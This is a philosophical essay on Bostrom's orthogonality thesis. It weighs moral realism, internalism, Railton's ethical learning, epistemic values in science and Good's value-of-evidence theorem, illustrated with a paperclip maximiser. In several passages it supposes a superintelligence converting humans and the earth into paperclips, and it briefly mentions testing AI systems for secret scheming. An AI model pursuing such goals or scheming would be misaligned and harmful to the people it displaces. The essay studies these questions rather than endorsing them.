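Parfit imagines a hedonist who doesn't mind future pain if it falls on a Tuesday. The man is a useful test case because he already knows the relevant facts. He knows that an operation on Tuesday would hurt more than one on Wednesday, that he himself would feel the pain, and that Tuesday is only a name in a conventional calendar. When Tuesday comes, he will mind the pain as much as anyone. Bostrom holds that such a man may be irrational but need not be unintelligent.

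The man Parfit describes wants to avoid pain on the days he cares about, and for that goal it is right to have the operation on Tuesday, even if it hurts more. But he would not plan impeccably for every goal. Suppose he wanted to suffer as little as possible over his whole life, and the operation involved ten units of pain on Tuesday or two on Wednesday. If his indifference led him to choose Tuesday, he would suffer eight units more than he needed to. A blind spot can therefore limit which goals an agent pursues well, so Bostrom's thesis needs the qualification "more or less."

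The man's goal also causes him trouble, because his attitude to the operation changes when the day arrives. On Monday he would pay to make the Tuesday booking binding. On Tuesday morning he would pay to get out of it and have the milder operation on Wednesday. His planning is flawed if he predictably spends money first to secure the booking and then to escape it. If he could modify himself on Monday, however, he would want to stop minding Tuesday's pain even on Tuesdays. That would make his planning consistent but his preferences even odder. Greater instrumental skill would correct the inconsistency without bringing him any closer to Parfit's view that pain matters equally on every day of the week.

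### Moral truth and motivation

Häggström thinks most of his argument would fail if three claims were all true: there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and any such agent that knows it will act on it. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. If it held, a paperclip maximiser that became intelligent enough would give up paperclips, unless morality favoured them.

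Moral realism is the view that there are moral truths that do not depend on what people think. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines motivational internalism as the view that there is a necessary link between sincerely judging an action to be wrong and having at least a minimal motivation not to do it. Externalists think that someone can sincerely judge that stealing is wrong and have no motivation not to steal.

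Both views are respectable. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, which gives these figures for specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is and how anyone could know about it:

| Question | Accept or lean towards | Accept or lean towards the opposite | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 65.35% | 25.88% | 11.40% |
| Moral internalism | 41.18% | 44.80% | 16.74% |

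The argument needs both views, so at most about 41% of these specialists accept both of its main premises. If the answers to the two questions were unrelated, the share would be about 27%. Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely than others to be externalists, so the actual share is probably below 27%.

Even these philosophers may not accept the kind of internalism the argument requires. A minimal motivation not to kill would not stop an agent that wanted paperclips very much. Many internalists also say the link holds only for people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. In Häggström's much stronger version, knowing the moral truth compels an agent to act on it.

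Dung's reply doesn't depend on these qualifications. He grants for the sake of argument that sincere moral judgement always motivates, and asks what internalists say about amoralists, people who understand morality very well and don't care about it. An amoralist might be a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent ethical advice and feels no inclination to follow it. Internalists don't usually deny that such people could exist. They say that the professor isn't sincerely judging anything to be wrong, perhaps because the professor uses "wrong" only to report what other people call wrong. Internalism therefore limits what counts as a moral judgement, without implying that learning ethics will change what anyone wants. If internalism is true, a superintelligence that states that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips never made a sincere moral judgement, which Dung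 says "is not comforting".

This reply seems right about what internalism means, but a realist could still object that an agent incapable of real moral judgement is missing some knowledge, and so is less intelligent than it might be. The realist would then have to show that the gap makes the agent worse at prediction or planning. A paperclip maximiser among people would need to predict their behaviour, which often depends on their moral views. But for that it only has to know what people consider wrong and how strongly they feel about it, which the amoral professor also knows. Unless sincere moral judgement adds some further ability, an agent could lack it without losing anything that Bostrom counts as intelligence.

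Müller and Cannon foresaw that defenders of the orthogonality thesis might separate moral insight from moral motivation. They ask whether that is possible, and whether a superintelligence without motivation would be dangerous. The second question is irrelevant, since a paperclip maximiser lacks only moral motivation. They also consider a relativist defence, which holds that no goal is better than any other and there is nothing to reflect on. Defenders of the thesis don't need relativism. Even if there are moral truths, intelligence and final goals can vary independently if an agent can know those truths without caring about them.

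Even if the Tall Order is true, goals that are better by an objective standard might not be better for people. Häggström considers the possibility that morality simply requires as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that acted on this would convert all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. It would convert human brains too, because they produce pleasure very inefficiently.

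Other possibilities lie between the Tall Order and the orthogonality thesis. Following a suggestion from Armstrong, Häggström pictures an agent's goal as a point that moves through the space of possible goals as the agent reflects. If the thesis holds for changing agents, most points are possible resting places. If the Tall Order holds, there is only one. But there might be several, each attracting the goals that start near it. Developers would then have some choice over a self-improving system's final goal, though less than the thesis implies. A small difference in the system's first goal could determine which resting place it reached.

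### A case for even odds

In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023), the blogger Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, puts his credence in the thesis near 50%. He thinks moral realism is about 85% likely. If it is true, he argues, an agent vastly more intelligent than any human would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would act accordingly if it were really rational. He compares this agent to Parfit's hedonist, who he thinks would start caring about what happens to him on Tuesdays if he were fully rational.

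Most of his supporting arguments are about knowledge. An AI would need mathematics to take over the world, and it would presumably know that there are no married bachelors. Nobody discovers these facts by observation, and he argues that an agent that can find them should be able to find moral facts too. OpenAI's GPT-4, which was new when he wrote, discussed morality as coherently as other subjects. We can imagine a brilliant reasoner who rejects only the theory of evolution, but nobody would expect a superintelligence to be like that, and he thinks a superintelligence blind to morality is just as improbable. These arguments are a fair reply to anyone who says that a paperclip maximiser would be ignorant of ethics, but defenders of the thesis generally say that it would know a great deal about ethics and not care.

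On motivation, he points out that people evolved to reproduce but have overcome some of their inherited aversions by reflecting on them. An AI with a strong built-in desire might do the same. Humans, however, started with many desires, including sympathy and a wish to justify themselves to others, and these may explain why reflection changed them. An agent that wanted only paperclips would have no such desires.

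Commenters on Adelstein's essay challenged his use of the hedonist. One argued that the man makes no factual mistake for greater intelligence to correct, and that it is circular to assume a sufficiently intelligent agent would be rational in Parfit's sense. Another compared possible beliefs to a spider's web with many centres, each a coherent and defensible set of views. On this view, reasoning moves a thinker towards the nearest centre, which may not be the true one. Adelstein replied that reasoning can do more than make existing beliefs coherent, and that it allows people to grasp new and deep truths. The two sides disagree about what reasoning is, and neither offers a way to test its view.

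His arithmetic also needs correcting. He adds that if realism is false then nothing matters, so people may have reason to act as if it were true, and he gives this wager a 50% chance of being sound. He then calculates the chance that realism is false and the wager also fails as 15% × 50%, or 7.5%, and concludes that realism is 92.5% likely. But a reason to act as if something were true doesn't make it any likelier or affect what an AI would discover, so the relevant figure is still 85%. If the thesis fails only through the discovery of moral truths, a credence of 50% implies that, if such truths exist, a superintelligence would have about a 59% chance of both finding them and acting on them. That is high for a step on which specialists are so divided, though he is estimating what a superintelligence would probably do, and Bostrom's thesis is only about what one could be like.

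In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions. He wants developers first to check, among other things, that the systems aren't secretly scheming, have a genuine interest in moral truth and are willing to change their values in response to new evidence. He accepts that misaligned systems would have alien values. On this account, high intelligence doesn't guarantee an interest in moral truth, and developers should instil it and test for it.

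He also borrows a distinction from philosophy to help explain when learning a moral truth would change an agent. One person may care about particular good things, such as forests, while another cares about whatever turns out to be good. If both learned that something else mattered more than forests, the second would turn to that instead, but the first might not. An agent whose final goal is to do whatever is good would revise its more specific aims as it learned more about morality, while keeping the same final goal. A paperclip maximiser is like the first person because it cares about a particular thing, paperclips.

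### Learning about the world and learning ethics

Adelstein and his critics mostly discuss what a finished superintelligence would do, while the philosopher Peter Railton asks how an agent becomes intelligent. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), he suggests that there may be a "root connection" between learning to respond well to evidence and learning to respond well to ethically important features of a situation, such as harm or unfairness. If there is, nobody could remove an AI's ethical sensitivity without seriously damaging its general intelligence. According to Kiener, in *Peter Railton's Uehiro Lectures 2022*, Railton is mainly interested in the partially intelligent systems that people already use, rather than in paperclip maximisers.

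Much of Railton's evidence comes from child development. Infants cannot check whether their eyes and memory are reliable before using them, so they have to trust them at first and correct errors later. He argues that they must also start by trusting other people, because otherwise they would miss the experiences from which they could learn whom to trust. By about nine months they can work out other people's goals, and in their second year they spontaneously help adults who are struggling with a task, without being promised a reward. As they learn to model other minds, they get better at understanding needs that differ from their own and at resolving conflicts. At three or four, children will resist an authority figure's rule if they think it is unfair or unduly harmful, so they do more than absorb what adults tell them.

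Railton also appeals to cooperation between adults. A two-year-old is about as good as a chimpanzee at solving problems alone, but can join others in a shared task and divide the rewards. Language and accumulated knowledge depend on this kind of cooperation. Psychopaths, who respond poorly to ethical considerations, tend to have problems with attention and impulse control and are bad at foreseeing harm, including to themselves. Manipulative people can be intelligent and successful, but he argues that they do well by exploiting communities they could not have built. No known human society consists mainly of such people.

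The evidence from adult moral judgement is weaker. Brain imaging suggests that people make ethical judgements with a network that they also use to remember events, imagine possible futures and infer what others are thinking, but Railton warns that it is too early for a definitive picture. When he polled his students about runaway trolleys, between 70% and 90% said they would wave five workers off the track, even though the same gesture would lure another man to his death. But 60% to 70% said that one should not beckon a man onto the track so that his body stops the trolley, and most said they would trust a roommate less who had beckoned the man. From these polls, which he calls only suggestive, Railton infers that people judge such acts partly by imagining what kind of person would perform them, which takes general social understanding.

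This evidence makes it plausible that people use much the same mental equipment to learn about ethics and about the rest of the world. It is less clear that learning about the world requires coming to care about ethics. Railton defines ethical sensitivity as the ability both to detect ethically important features and to respond to them appropriately, but the imaging results bear mainly on detection. The evidence about psychopaths does concern motivation, although it may show only that the same damage causes both problems. Manipulative people are a problem for the hypothesis, because they evidently learn a good deal about others without caring much for them. Railton's point about communities is a good answer if intelligence depends on cooperation between independent agents. But a system that could learn from existing human writing, or divide its work among copies of itself, might get many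 of the same benefits without trusting anyone.

Dung objects that Railton's hypothesis at most makes it likely that a superintelligence would be moral, which is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. This is correct for weak orthogonality. Strong orthogonality is more vulnerable to the hypothesis, because it would be false if an agent with no ethical concern were harder to build or less capable than others. The hypothesis also matters for self-improvement, because an agent that improves itself has to keep learning. If it could learn well only by cooperating with others, a paperclip maximiser would have a reason to cooperate for as long as it needed them. Railton's evidence does not settle whether it would also come to value cooperation for its own sake, as children apparently do.

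## Whether the standards of good reasoning are themselves values

Railton suspected that an agent has to care about ethics in order to learn well. A more modest objection to the orthogonality thesis leaves ethics out. On this view, anyone who reasons well already values certain things, such as simplicity, consistency and accuracy, and an agent that didn't value them could not improve itself. The argument has four steps:

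1. To improve itself, an agent has to decide what to investigate, which hypotheses to prefer and when it has enough evidence.
2. Evidence alone does not settle these questions.
3. Whatever does settle them works as a value.
4. The power to improve oneself is therefore not independent of one's values.

Suppose the chess robot is testing a new algorithm for choosing moves, and the algorithm has won 600 of its 1,000 games against the old one. The robot could look next at openings or endgames. It could conclude that the algorithm is stronger in general, or only against this opponent. It could install the algorithm now or play another thousand games. The robot can't settle these choices from the 600 wins alone.

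The orthogonality thesis, however, is about final goals. People use the word "value" more loosely, for almost anything that guides a choice and isn't simply a fact. If the standards of good reasoning are values only in this loose sense, all four steps can be true without contradicting the thesis.

### When the evidence is strong enough

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements as part of their scientific work. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People want to be very sure before they accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, but they need less certainty to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Statisticians face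 the same choice when they set a significance level, because the data don't determine which level to use. If they work at the 5% level instead of the 1% level, they accept a higher risk of false positives.

Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. They should assign probabilities and let other people act on them. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus, and that someone might give to children or to pet monkeys. Suppose the batch is safe with probability 0.98 and a safe inoculation is worth 1 in either case. Infecting a child is as bad as losing 100, and infecting a monkey is as bad as losing 10. The expected values are:

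Child: 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02

Monkey: 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.78

The physician should refuse the vaccine and the vet should use it, although they agree completely about the evidence. A single verdict on whether the vaccine is safe would be wrong for one of them. On Jeffrey's account, values matter only when somebody decides what to do.

Rudner had foreseen this reply. He said that a scientist who puts the probability at 0.98 has still accepted a hypothesis, that the probability is 0.98. Jeffrey answered that the scientist need not accept that either. This seems right, since a person can be fairly sure that it will rain without having any view about how sure they are. But Jeffrey admitted that his position had great difficulties. It requires a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and he noted that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had developed such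 a theory, described choosing a measure of support as a practical decision.

John Norton (2021), in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, argues that Rudner confuses two roles. A scientist who only reports how well the evidence supports a hypothesis makes no ethical judgement, but a scientist who recommends a drug to the public makes one as a member of society. A self-improving agent has both roles, because it tests the new algorithm and installs it. Values therefore affect its decision, but through the utility function it already has, as with the physician and the vet. A robot that would lose a lot by installing a bad algorithm will test for longer, whether its goal is to win at chess or to make paperclips.

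Rudner's argument applies better to agents with limited memory. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, thinks Rudner's critics were right but revives his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly because of the form in which they must report their results. A limited agent is in a similar position towards its future self. It can't store a probability for everything, so it has to treat some matters as settled, and which ones it can safely settle depends on how bad a mistake would be. That depends on its goals, but an agent with almost any goal could estimate it.

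### Which hypothesis to prefer

An agent can use Jeffrey's method to decide how to act on its probabilities, but it needs probabilities to start from. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn lists five characteristics of a good theory: accuracy, consistency with itself and with other accepted theories, broad scope, simplicity, and fruitfulness, meaning that it leads to new findings. Scientists share these criteria, but the criteria are imprecise and often conflict.

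Kuhn's main example is Copernicus, whose theory put the sun at the centre instead of the earth. It was no more accurate than Ptolemy's older theory until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Ptolemy's theory was more consistent with the physics of the time, which explained falling stones and water pumps on the assumption that the earth stood still. Copernicus's theory was simpler only in that it explained the general pattern of the motions with one circle per planet, where Ptolemy's needed two. Predicting a planet's position took about as much work with either theory.

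Conflicts between criteria can be hard to resolve even in principle. Suppose three theories rank A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on simplicity, and C, A, B on scope. Then A beats B on two criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so counting criteria produces no winner. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* discusses an argument by the philosopher Samir Okasha, who used a theorem about voting to show that no rule satisfying certain desirable conditions can turn such rankings into a single overall ranking. A scientist can escape the problem by judging how much better each theory is on each criterion and weighting the criteria by importance, but the evidence does not determine those weights.

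Helen Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, describes the general difficulty: a theory's content goes beyond what anyone has observed, so no amount of data can single out one theory. *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* approaches Kuhn's problem through Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities. For rival hypotheses *H* and *K* and evidence *E*, the theorem implies:

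P(*H* | *E*) / P(*K* | *E*) = [P(*H*) / P(*K*)] × [P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | *K*)]

Let *H* be the hypothesis that the robot's new algorithm is stronger, and *K* the hypothesis that it is stronger except on Tuesdays. If the robot has never tested the algorithm on a Tuesday, both hypotheses predict the results equally well, and the last fraction is 1. A robot that began by thinking *H* a thousand times more likely than *K* still thinks so, while one that began with the opposite odds keeps those odds and goes on using the old algorithm on Tuesdays. A test on a Tuesday would decide between *H* and *K*, but not between *H* and the hypothesis that the new algorithm is stronger except on Tuesdays next year. Any agent that learns from experience needs some initial leaning that did not come from that experience, so the second step of the argument is correct.

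The leaning is less clearly a value. Kuhn calls his criteria values because they influence a choice without dictating it. Norton objects that people pursue values as ends and are free to choose them, whereas scientists use these criteria as means to the truth, and the world determines which ones work. Reading entrails is a poor guide to the truth, however much a community esteems it. Consistency is a good guide because an inconsistent theory must contain at least one falsehood, and simplicity is a good guide only where background facts make it one. Howard Sankey, in *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, also defends the norms of scientific method as reliable means to the truth, though he grants that scientists need judgement to weigh them against each other.

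The philosopher Hilary Putnam disagreed. He argued that coherence, simplicity and plausibility are genuine values, and that nobody can justify them simply by pointing to their success, because people must use the same standards to judge what has succeeded. This is a serious problem for Norton's reply, because a robot with strange views about Tuesdays will interpret its own record using those views and may never discover that its standards are bad.

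But Putnam's point concerns how anyone could justify a standard. It implies that a self-improving agent must start with reasonably good standards, just as it must start with some memory, but it implies nothing about what the agent wants. A robot that prefers simple hypotheses does not try to make the world simpler, and it will drop a simple hypothesis when the evidence goes against it. If simplicity were one of its final goals, it would have a reason to make the world simpler and to keep a simple hypothesis despite the evidence.

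### Which questions to ask

Some philosophers answered early versions of Rudner's claim by saying that choosing a problem comes before scientific method and isn't part of it. That answer doesn't work for a self-improving agent, because its ability to improve itself depends largely on choosing the right problems.

A utility function can settle some of these choices. Jeffrey considers an inquiry that yields knowledge worth 1,000 if it succeeds and wastes effort worth 1 if it fails. It is worth starting even if the chance of success is about one in a thousand. Thomas Kelly (2002), in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, points out that a perfectly rational believer could choose all its questions by their expected usefulness. Its beliefs would then tend to be useful, but it would have good evidence for each. A paperclip maximiser of this kind would know a great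 deal about steel and little about poetry, without holding any irrational beliefs.

However, no real agent can calculate the value of every possible question, and Francis Heylighen bases a stronger objection on this in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. A game of chess with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30<sup>60</sup> possible sequences, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, more than the number of particles in the universe. Outside chess, there is no limit to what might happen next. An agent that wanted to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites and software bugs, and also how its remedies affect each other, since replacing wood with metal to stop termites creates a risk of rust. AI researchers call this the frame problem.

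Heylighen argues that organisms avoid being overwhelmed because evolution has given them many built-in evaluations, which direct their attention to what is relevant. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous, so the animal never has to work out what would happen if it swallowed. In his view, an agent that judged everything by a single utility function would lack these filters and be overwhelmed.

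Chess is an awkward example for this argument. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached a superhuman level given only the rules, by playing against itself. It examined only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of moves, because it had learned which moves were worth examining, and its only reward was for the result of the game. An agent with a single goal can therefore learn its own filters, at least where practice is easy and the results are clear. Heylighen accepts that computing power helps greatly with well-structured problems such as chess. He expects it to help much less with societies or markets, where information is unreliable and surprises are common. He may be right, but these difficulties would also limit agents with many values.

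His account of large language models also fits the orthogonality thesis better than he allows. He says these models learn human values along with human knowledge, and that this is how they identify what is relevant. But he also says they have no goals of their own, only those their users give them. If a system can apply the same competence to whatever goal a user gives it, its competence and its goals are largely independent, even if its learned values keep it from considering certain means.

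### Whether good reasoning is only a means

If good reasoning did require a particular final goal, that goal would most likely be truth. Philosophers have long disputed whether the reason people should follow the evidence is that it helps them get what they want. A seminar handout, *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), quotes Kelly's definition of the view that this is the reason, which holds that epistemic rationality is "a species of instrumental rationality" in the service of a person's cognitive goals.

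Kelly rejects this view. His example is an athlete with overwhelming evidence that she will do badly. Believing it may make her do worse, but the belief is still rational, and a useful false belief would not be. In a 2003 paper he added what philosophers now call the too-few-reasons objection. Evidence seems to give people reason to believe things even when the belief would serve none of their goals. Someone who sees a cat on a mat has reason to believe the cat is there, whether or not they care about cats.

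James Willoughby (2022), in *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, defends the instrumental view by comparing good reasoning to health. Health is worth having even for people who don't value it for its own sake, because it helps with a career, a relationship or a game of golf. He calls such a thing an embedded goal, and says a person can have one without knowing it. A child who wants to win at chess has an embedded goal of castling early, even if they have never heard of castling. Following the evidence is useful in the same way. It helps people find food and win promotions, keeps them in practice for when the stakes are high, and makes others willing to trust them. Willoughby gives up the claim that everyone has such reason to follow the evidence in every case, which he thinks earlier instrumentalists were wrong to defend.

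His theory relies on people having many goals that change over time, whereas a paperclip maximiser has one fixed final goal. It would still have many instrumental goals, such as getting steel and electricity, and accurate beliefs would help with most of them.

This dispute has limited bearing on the orthogonality thesis, because neither view implies that an agent has to want truth for its own sake. If Willoughby is right, nearly every final goal gives an agent some reason to reason well. If Kelly is right, any agent, including a paperclip maximiser, has reason to follow the evidence whatever its goals are.

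### How to value accuracy

An agent that did want accurate beliefs would have to want them in a particular way. Suppose it has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.7 that it will rain, and it has to report a number *q* between 0 and 1. A linear score gives it *q* points if it rains and 1 − *q* if it doesn't, so its expected score is

0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q*

This rises steadily with *q*, and the best report is 1. The quadratic score, also called the Brier score, is a penalty equal to the square of the distance from the truth. The expected penalty is

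0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*²

This is smallest when *q* is 0.7, so the agent does best to report what it believes.

| Report | Expected linear score (higher is better) | Expected Brier penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Both scores reward closeness to the truth, and either seems a natural way of caring about accuracy. But a self-modifying agent that judged its beliefs by the linear score would consider itself improved if it became certain of everything it thought more likely than not. If it then acted on its certainty, it would risk ten paperclips on rain to win one. That bet loses 2.3 paperclips on average by the agent's original credence.

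A critic of the orthogonality thesis might say that self-improvement therefore does require a specific value, namely the right kind of score. But an agent can arrive at the right score without valuing accuracy at all. Imagine that a paperclip maximiser can buy tickets that each pay one paperclip if it rains. The prices vary evenly between zero and one paperclip, and it buys whenever the price is below its credence *q*. If the chance of rain is 0.7, its average gain per offer is

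0.7*q* − *q*²/2

This is greatest when *q* is 0.7, at 0.245 paperclips. When *q* is 1, it is only 0.2. The difference of 0.045 is half the difference between the two Brier penalties, and the ratio is the same for any other pair of credences. An agent that cares only about paperclips will therefore rank its possible credences just as the Brier score does.

The result depends on the offers. If every ticket cost less than half a paperclip, an agent with a credence of 0.7 and one that was certain of rain would buy the same tickets and do equally well, so the maximiser would have no reason to want the more accurate credence. The instrumental value of accuracy, and of information in general, therefore depends on an agent's goals and circumstances.

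### Trading belief against value

In these examples it was clear which numbers were the agent's beliefs and which were its values. Taylor, who rejects the strong form of the thesis, argues that this division is partly arbitrary. Suppose an agent thinks that two possible worlds are equally likely and has to choose between actions A and B. Now change its probabilities from (1/2, 1/2) to (2/3, 1/3), and halve the utility of everything that happens in the first world:

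| | Utility of A (world 1, world 2) | Utility of B (world 1, world 2) | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities 1/2 and 1/2 | 6, 2 | 2, 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 | 3, 2 | 1, 8 | 8/3 | 10/3 |

The change multiplies both expected utilities by 2/3, so the agent still chooses B. Its choice between any other two actions would also stay the same, because choices depend on each world's probability times its utility, and these products have all shrunk in the same proportion. New evidence would not make the two agents choose differently either, provided they agree on how likely the evidence is in each world. An observer who saw only their choices could not tell whether an agent thought the first world more likely or cared less about what happened in it.

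Taylor infers that if intelligence constrains beliefs, as it surely does, it probably constrains values too. This gives some support to the third step of the argument, because an agent's initial leanings and its utilities affect its choices in the same way. But this trade between probabilities and utilities is limited. Halving every utility in the first world doesn't change the order of outcomes within that world, so an agent that preferred a paperclip to a staple there still does. No adjustment of this kind can turn a paperclip maximiser into an agent that wants staples or human happiness. The trade also doesn't connect any goal with better reasoning, since every utility function has an equivalent under the new probabilities.

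Taylor regards this as one of the weaker arguments against the thesis. A defender can say that intelligence corrects some of an agent's beliefs, and that the leanings no evidence could correct can vary as freely as its final goals. Taylor doubts that anyone can cleanly separate those leanings from the correctable beliefs in a limited agent, whose leanings keep changing as it thinks. This doubt about how real minds work is reasonable, but the two-world calculation doesn't support it.

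### Practices instead of goals

A more radical view is that good reasoners don't have final goals. Peli Grietzer argues in *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, February 2026) that people act rationally by taking part in practices, such as mathematics or friendship. Each practice has its own standards, and acting well by those standards tends to make further good action possible. The mathematician Terence Tao, for example, describes good mathematics as part of a larger story that generates more good mathematics. A mathematician tries to advance mathematics by doing it well, and on Grietzer's view it is artificial to ask whether an excellent proof is a means or an end.

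The usefulness of truth bears on whether truth is a final goal. A sceptic may find it a strange coincidence that something worth having for its own sake is also so useful, and conclude that people value truth only because it is useful. The Gradient's essay concludes instead that the usefulness of truth is evidence that people are right to care about it, because the forms of excellence in human life generally support one another.

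The essay also argues that an agent can want truth too single-mindedly. Citing the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright, it says that scientists who wanted only to spread as much truth as possible would predictably resort to propaganda, fraud and bribery. Science works because scientists try to spread what they believe by doing good research. If so, the disposition that supports inquiry is a commitment to certain ways of acting, and a desire to maximise truth would be a poor substitute.

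This is a plausible account of how people reason, and an AI with such a commitment might improve itself very well. But the essay doesn't show that other agents couldn't. It concedes that agents that pursue goals by whatever means work best "may well be a natural type of agent", and a note adds that one could still describe the agents it favours as maximising expected utility, although the utility function would look unnatural. The essay mainly argues that developers should build AI systems that take part in practices, and developers could accept that argument and the orthogonality thesis together.

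### Standards without final goals

On a simpler account, an agent could have standards of reasoning without wanting anything in particular. Following the evidence may be part of having beliefs, much as moving bishops diagonally is part of playing chess. Players follow that rule without wanting bishops to move diagonally. Kelly observes that strong evidence for a claim usually makes people believe it, while learning that the belief would be useful usually does not. A weather forecasting program also revises its probabilities when it receives new measurements, and nobody supposes that it wants its forecasts to be true.

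Wanting accurate beliefs for their own sake is different, and it can lead to strange behaviour. Kelly borrows an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman, in which someone will receive a large sum of money if they come to believe that their office lights are on. They can earn it by switching the lights on. Similarly, an agent whose final goal was to have accurate beliefs could make its beliefs more accurate by changing the world, for instance by destroying whatever it found hard to predict. Its standards of reasoning might be no better than a paperclip maximiser's.

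The comparison with chess is weaker for agents that can modify themselves. People can't simply decide to believe something, but a self-modifying agent might be able to rewrite the part of itself that responds to evidence. It would then need a reason to leave that part alone or to improve it. The four-step argument is strongest here, because the agent's final goal now affects whether it keeps reasoning well. For most goals, however, an instrumental reason would seem to be enough. If the paperclip maximiser made itself worse at following the evidence, it would generally expect to make fewer paperclips.

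These standards are also not moral ones. None of Kuhn's five criteria concerns harm or fairness, and an agent could satisfy all of them while planning to turn the earth into paperclips. The Gradient's essay considers an AI devoted to mathematical excellence and acknowledges that it is hard to say whether such a system would count seizing the earth's resources for computing power as part of doing mathematics. Even if Putnam was right that ethical values could be as objective as epistemic ones, accepting the epistemic values would not make an agent care about the ethical ones.

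The argument therefore fails Dung's test, under which a critic must show that some ability requires particular final goals. Its conclusion is true if "values" includes standards of reasoning, because an agent with bad enough standards could not improve itself. But an agent with good standards can have nearly any final goal, except those that conflict with the standards. For example, an agent that wanted above all to think well of itself, or to keep believing that the world is simple, would have a reason to ignore evidence it needed to improve.

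Strong orthogonality is harder to defend, because an agent that enjoys finding things out might learn what is relevant with less effort than one that has to work out whether the answer to each new question will lead to more paperclips.

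## When an agent's goals give it reason to seek truth, and when to deceive itself

A paperclip maximiser with no curiosity has to work out which answers are worth having. Suppose it must choose between two designs for a factory. Design A will make 100 paperclips for certain. Design B will make 300 with probability 0.3 and otherwise none, so its expected output is 90. With nothing more to go on, the maximiser should choose A. If it could first find out whether B would work, it would build B three times in ten and A the rest of the time, and its expected output would be

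0.3 × 300 + 0.7 × 100 = 160

The answer is therefore worth up to 60 paperclips to the maximiser, and a less reliable answer is worth less. If a trial run gives the right verdict 80% of the time, whether or not B works, the maximiser expects 134 paperclips with the trial, 34 more than without it. A trial that is right only 53% of the time is worth nothing, because A would still be the better bet after a verdict that B works.

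### Why free evidence cannot hurt

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that if looking at evidence uses up nothing the agent values, an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking before it chooses, and it expects to do better if there is any chance that the evidence will change its choice. As Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a gambler should prefer a probability based on a great deal of evidence to one based on little, when each can be correct given the evidence behind it. Others had already found much the same answer, including Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note and the logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931.

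The factory example is enough to show how the proof works. Multiply each design's output by the probability of the case in which it occurs:

| | Design A | Design B | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| B would work (probability 0.3) | 30 | 90 | 90 |
| B would fail (probability 0.7) | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 160 |

An agent that decides now has to pick one design and gets the total for that column. An agent that looks first can take the larger number in each row. Its total can't be smaller than either column's, and it is larger unless one design is at least as good in both rows. If *g*(*e*, *a*) is the entry for result *e* and option *a*, the theorem is

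Σₑ maxₐ *g*(*e*, *a*) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ *g*(*e*, *a*)

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare the agent that looks first to a government that can choose the best tax rates for each American state instead of one set for the whole country. The guarantee covers only expected results, so a misleading trial could still lead the maximiser to build a factory that makes nothing.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms sets out Good's assumptions. The agent must be able to get the evidence without giving anything up, and getting it must not change the facts that matter. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello breaks the second condition when he checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which leaves it useless when they need it. The agent must also be certain that it will revise its beliefs by Bayes's theorem and then choose the best option. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who has good reason not to look at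 the result of an experiment, because his captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows.

This last assumption is the most likely to fail for a self-improving agent, which starts out with flaws it would like to correct. If the agent knows that it overreacts to a certain kind of evidence, it may be rational to avoid that evidence until it has fixed the problem.

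Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem can fail even without such flaws. Their example is a clock with one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings, so a glance locates the hand only to within one position. One bet pays a dollar if the position is odd and another pays a dollar if it is even, and each costs 60 cents. Neither bet is worth taking before the observer looks. If the hand is at 53, a glance narrows the possibilities to 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so the observer bets on even and loses. The same happens wherever the hand is, so anyone who looks will lose 60 cents. The example depends on the debatable claim that people can receive evidence without knowing exactly what it is. An agent with access to its own sensor records would see that the glance had left 52, 53 and 54, and could infer that the hand was at 53.

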